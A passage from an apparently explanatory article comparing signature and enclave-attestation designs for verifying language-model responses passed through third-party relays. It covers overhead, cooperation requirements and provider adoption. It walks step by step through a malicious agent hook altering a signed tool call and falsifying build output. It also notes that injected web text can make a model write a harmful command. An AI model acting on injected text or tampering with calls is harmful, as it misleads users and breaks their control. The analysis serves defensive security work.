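In this design, the record also leaks information about the messages. Outsiders who obtain it and suspect that a request was one of two known texts can hash both and see which one matches.

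In software tests without an enclave, the design added about 0.44 milliseconds to the slowest 5% of requests when requests ran one at a time. Its peak capacity was 78.9% of an ordinary relay's. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves completed 30 requests to a live model. The contracts in that test each allowed only one route, so the researchers tested switching between providers only with simulated responses.

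### Who has to cooperate

| Design | Who has to take part | What the relay's operator can still read | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | The model provider, and a user with the shim | Everything, or only the routing details if the user turns on encryption | The provider signed this tool call for this request and turn |
| AEX | The provider or another trusted signer, and a client that checks | Everything | The signer linked the complete answer to this request |
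| AEGIS | The relay's operator, and a user with the sidecar | Sizes, timing, accounts, token counts and the user's credential for the relay | The reviewed program carried the messages unchanged to and from an approved provider |
| Gateway-path provenance | The relay's operator, and a client that checks | Sizes, timing and the signed record, including the route, charge and hashes | An approved program followed the client's rules and delivered the complete answer |

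None of these checks proves that the answer is correct or that the provider ran the model it named. If malicious text in a web page causes the model to write a harmful command, the provider will sign that command and AEGIS will deliver it unchanged.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a user could adopt sign-c independently, but a shim has no signature to check until someone in front of the model signs the responses. The work looks modest for a provider, which would need a key pair, one signature per response and an extra header to carry it.

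There is no good evidence that any major provider had begun to sign whole responses or tool calls by late 2026. Luo and colleagues wrote that providers attached nothing a client could use to verify a response, and Liu and colleagues also found that no provider enforced such a check. In the autumn, Wu and colleagues discussed signatures and attested relays only as research, and noted that both need support from the provider or the relay. These accounts come from researchers, not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a provider may have introduced signing recently or on a limited scale.

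Providers may hesitate to sign responses. Some of the customers who would benefit use relays to get access from regions the provider doesn't serve. A public signature would also make it easier to prove that a leaked tool call was genuine. But signing would also benefit companies that run their own gateways, and providers want to keep those customers.

Relay operators can offer attestation without waiting for providers. Attested relays already exist, although Xie and colleagues say that the earlier ones change messages inside the enclave and let the client verify the relay only after it has sent its text. An operator who wants to steal data has no reason to offer attestation, so it will mainly help users who can refuse relays without it. A company can make attestation a condition of purchase, but someone who uses the cheapest reseller because nothing else is available may not have that choice.

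### Changes on the user's own computer

All four designs assume that the software at the user's end is honest. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software, and the gateway-path design excludes a compromised client. Hooks and browser extensions work at exactly that end. Suppose the user has installed sign-c and a plugin with a malicious hook:

1. The model writes the tool call that changes "4.2" to "4.1", and the provider signs it.
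2. The relay forwards the call unchanged, and the shim accepts the signature.
3. The harness runs its hooks before the edit, and the malicious hook replaces "4.1" with "4.0".
4. The harness writes "4.0" into the file.

The signature was valid, and nothing checks the call again. The hook can also replace the build's error text in row 5 before the shim signs the next request, so the provider receives a false result with a valid signature from the user's computer. AEGIS would not prevent either change, because it protects only the traffic between the sidecar and the provider.

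A browser extension can likewise act before any program signs or encrypts the request, or after the check on the answer has succeeded.

The harness could narrow this gap by checking the signature again after all hooks have run, immediately before it carries out the call. That would catch the changed version number, but it would also reject changes from useful hooks, such as one an administrator installed to correct a dangerous argument. With the record of hook changes that Li and colleagues recommend, the harness could accept changes from approved hooks, much as an AEX client accepts them from trusted relays. A hook command with the user's full permissions could still replace the shim's saved key or the shim itself, so the key and the checking program would need to be stored where hooks can't write.

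For a website chatbot, the plugin's server is the client that sends requests to the provider. A signature or an attested relay would protect that server from a relay between it and the provider, but would not protect the visitor from the plugin. If the plugin passed the provider's AEX signature on to the visitor's browser, the browser could check that the model had written the answer, but the visitor still couldn't tell what the plugin had put in the system message.
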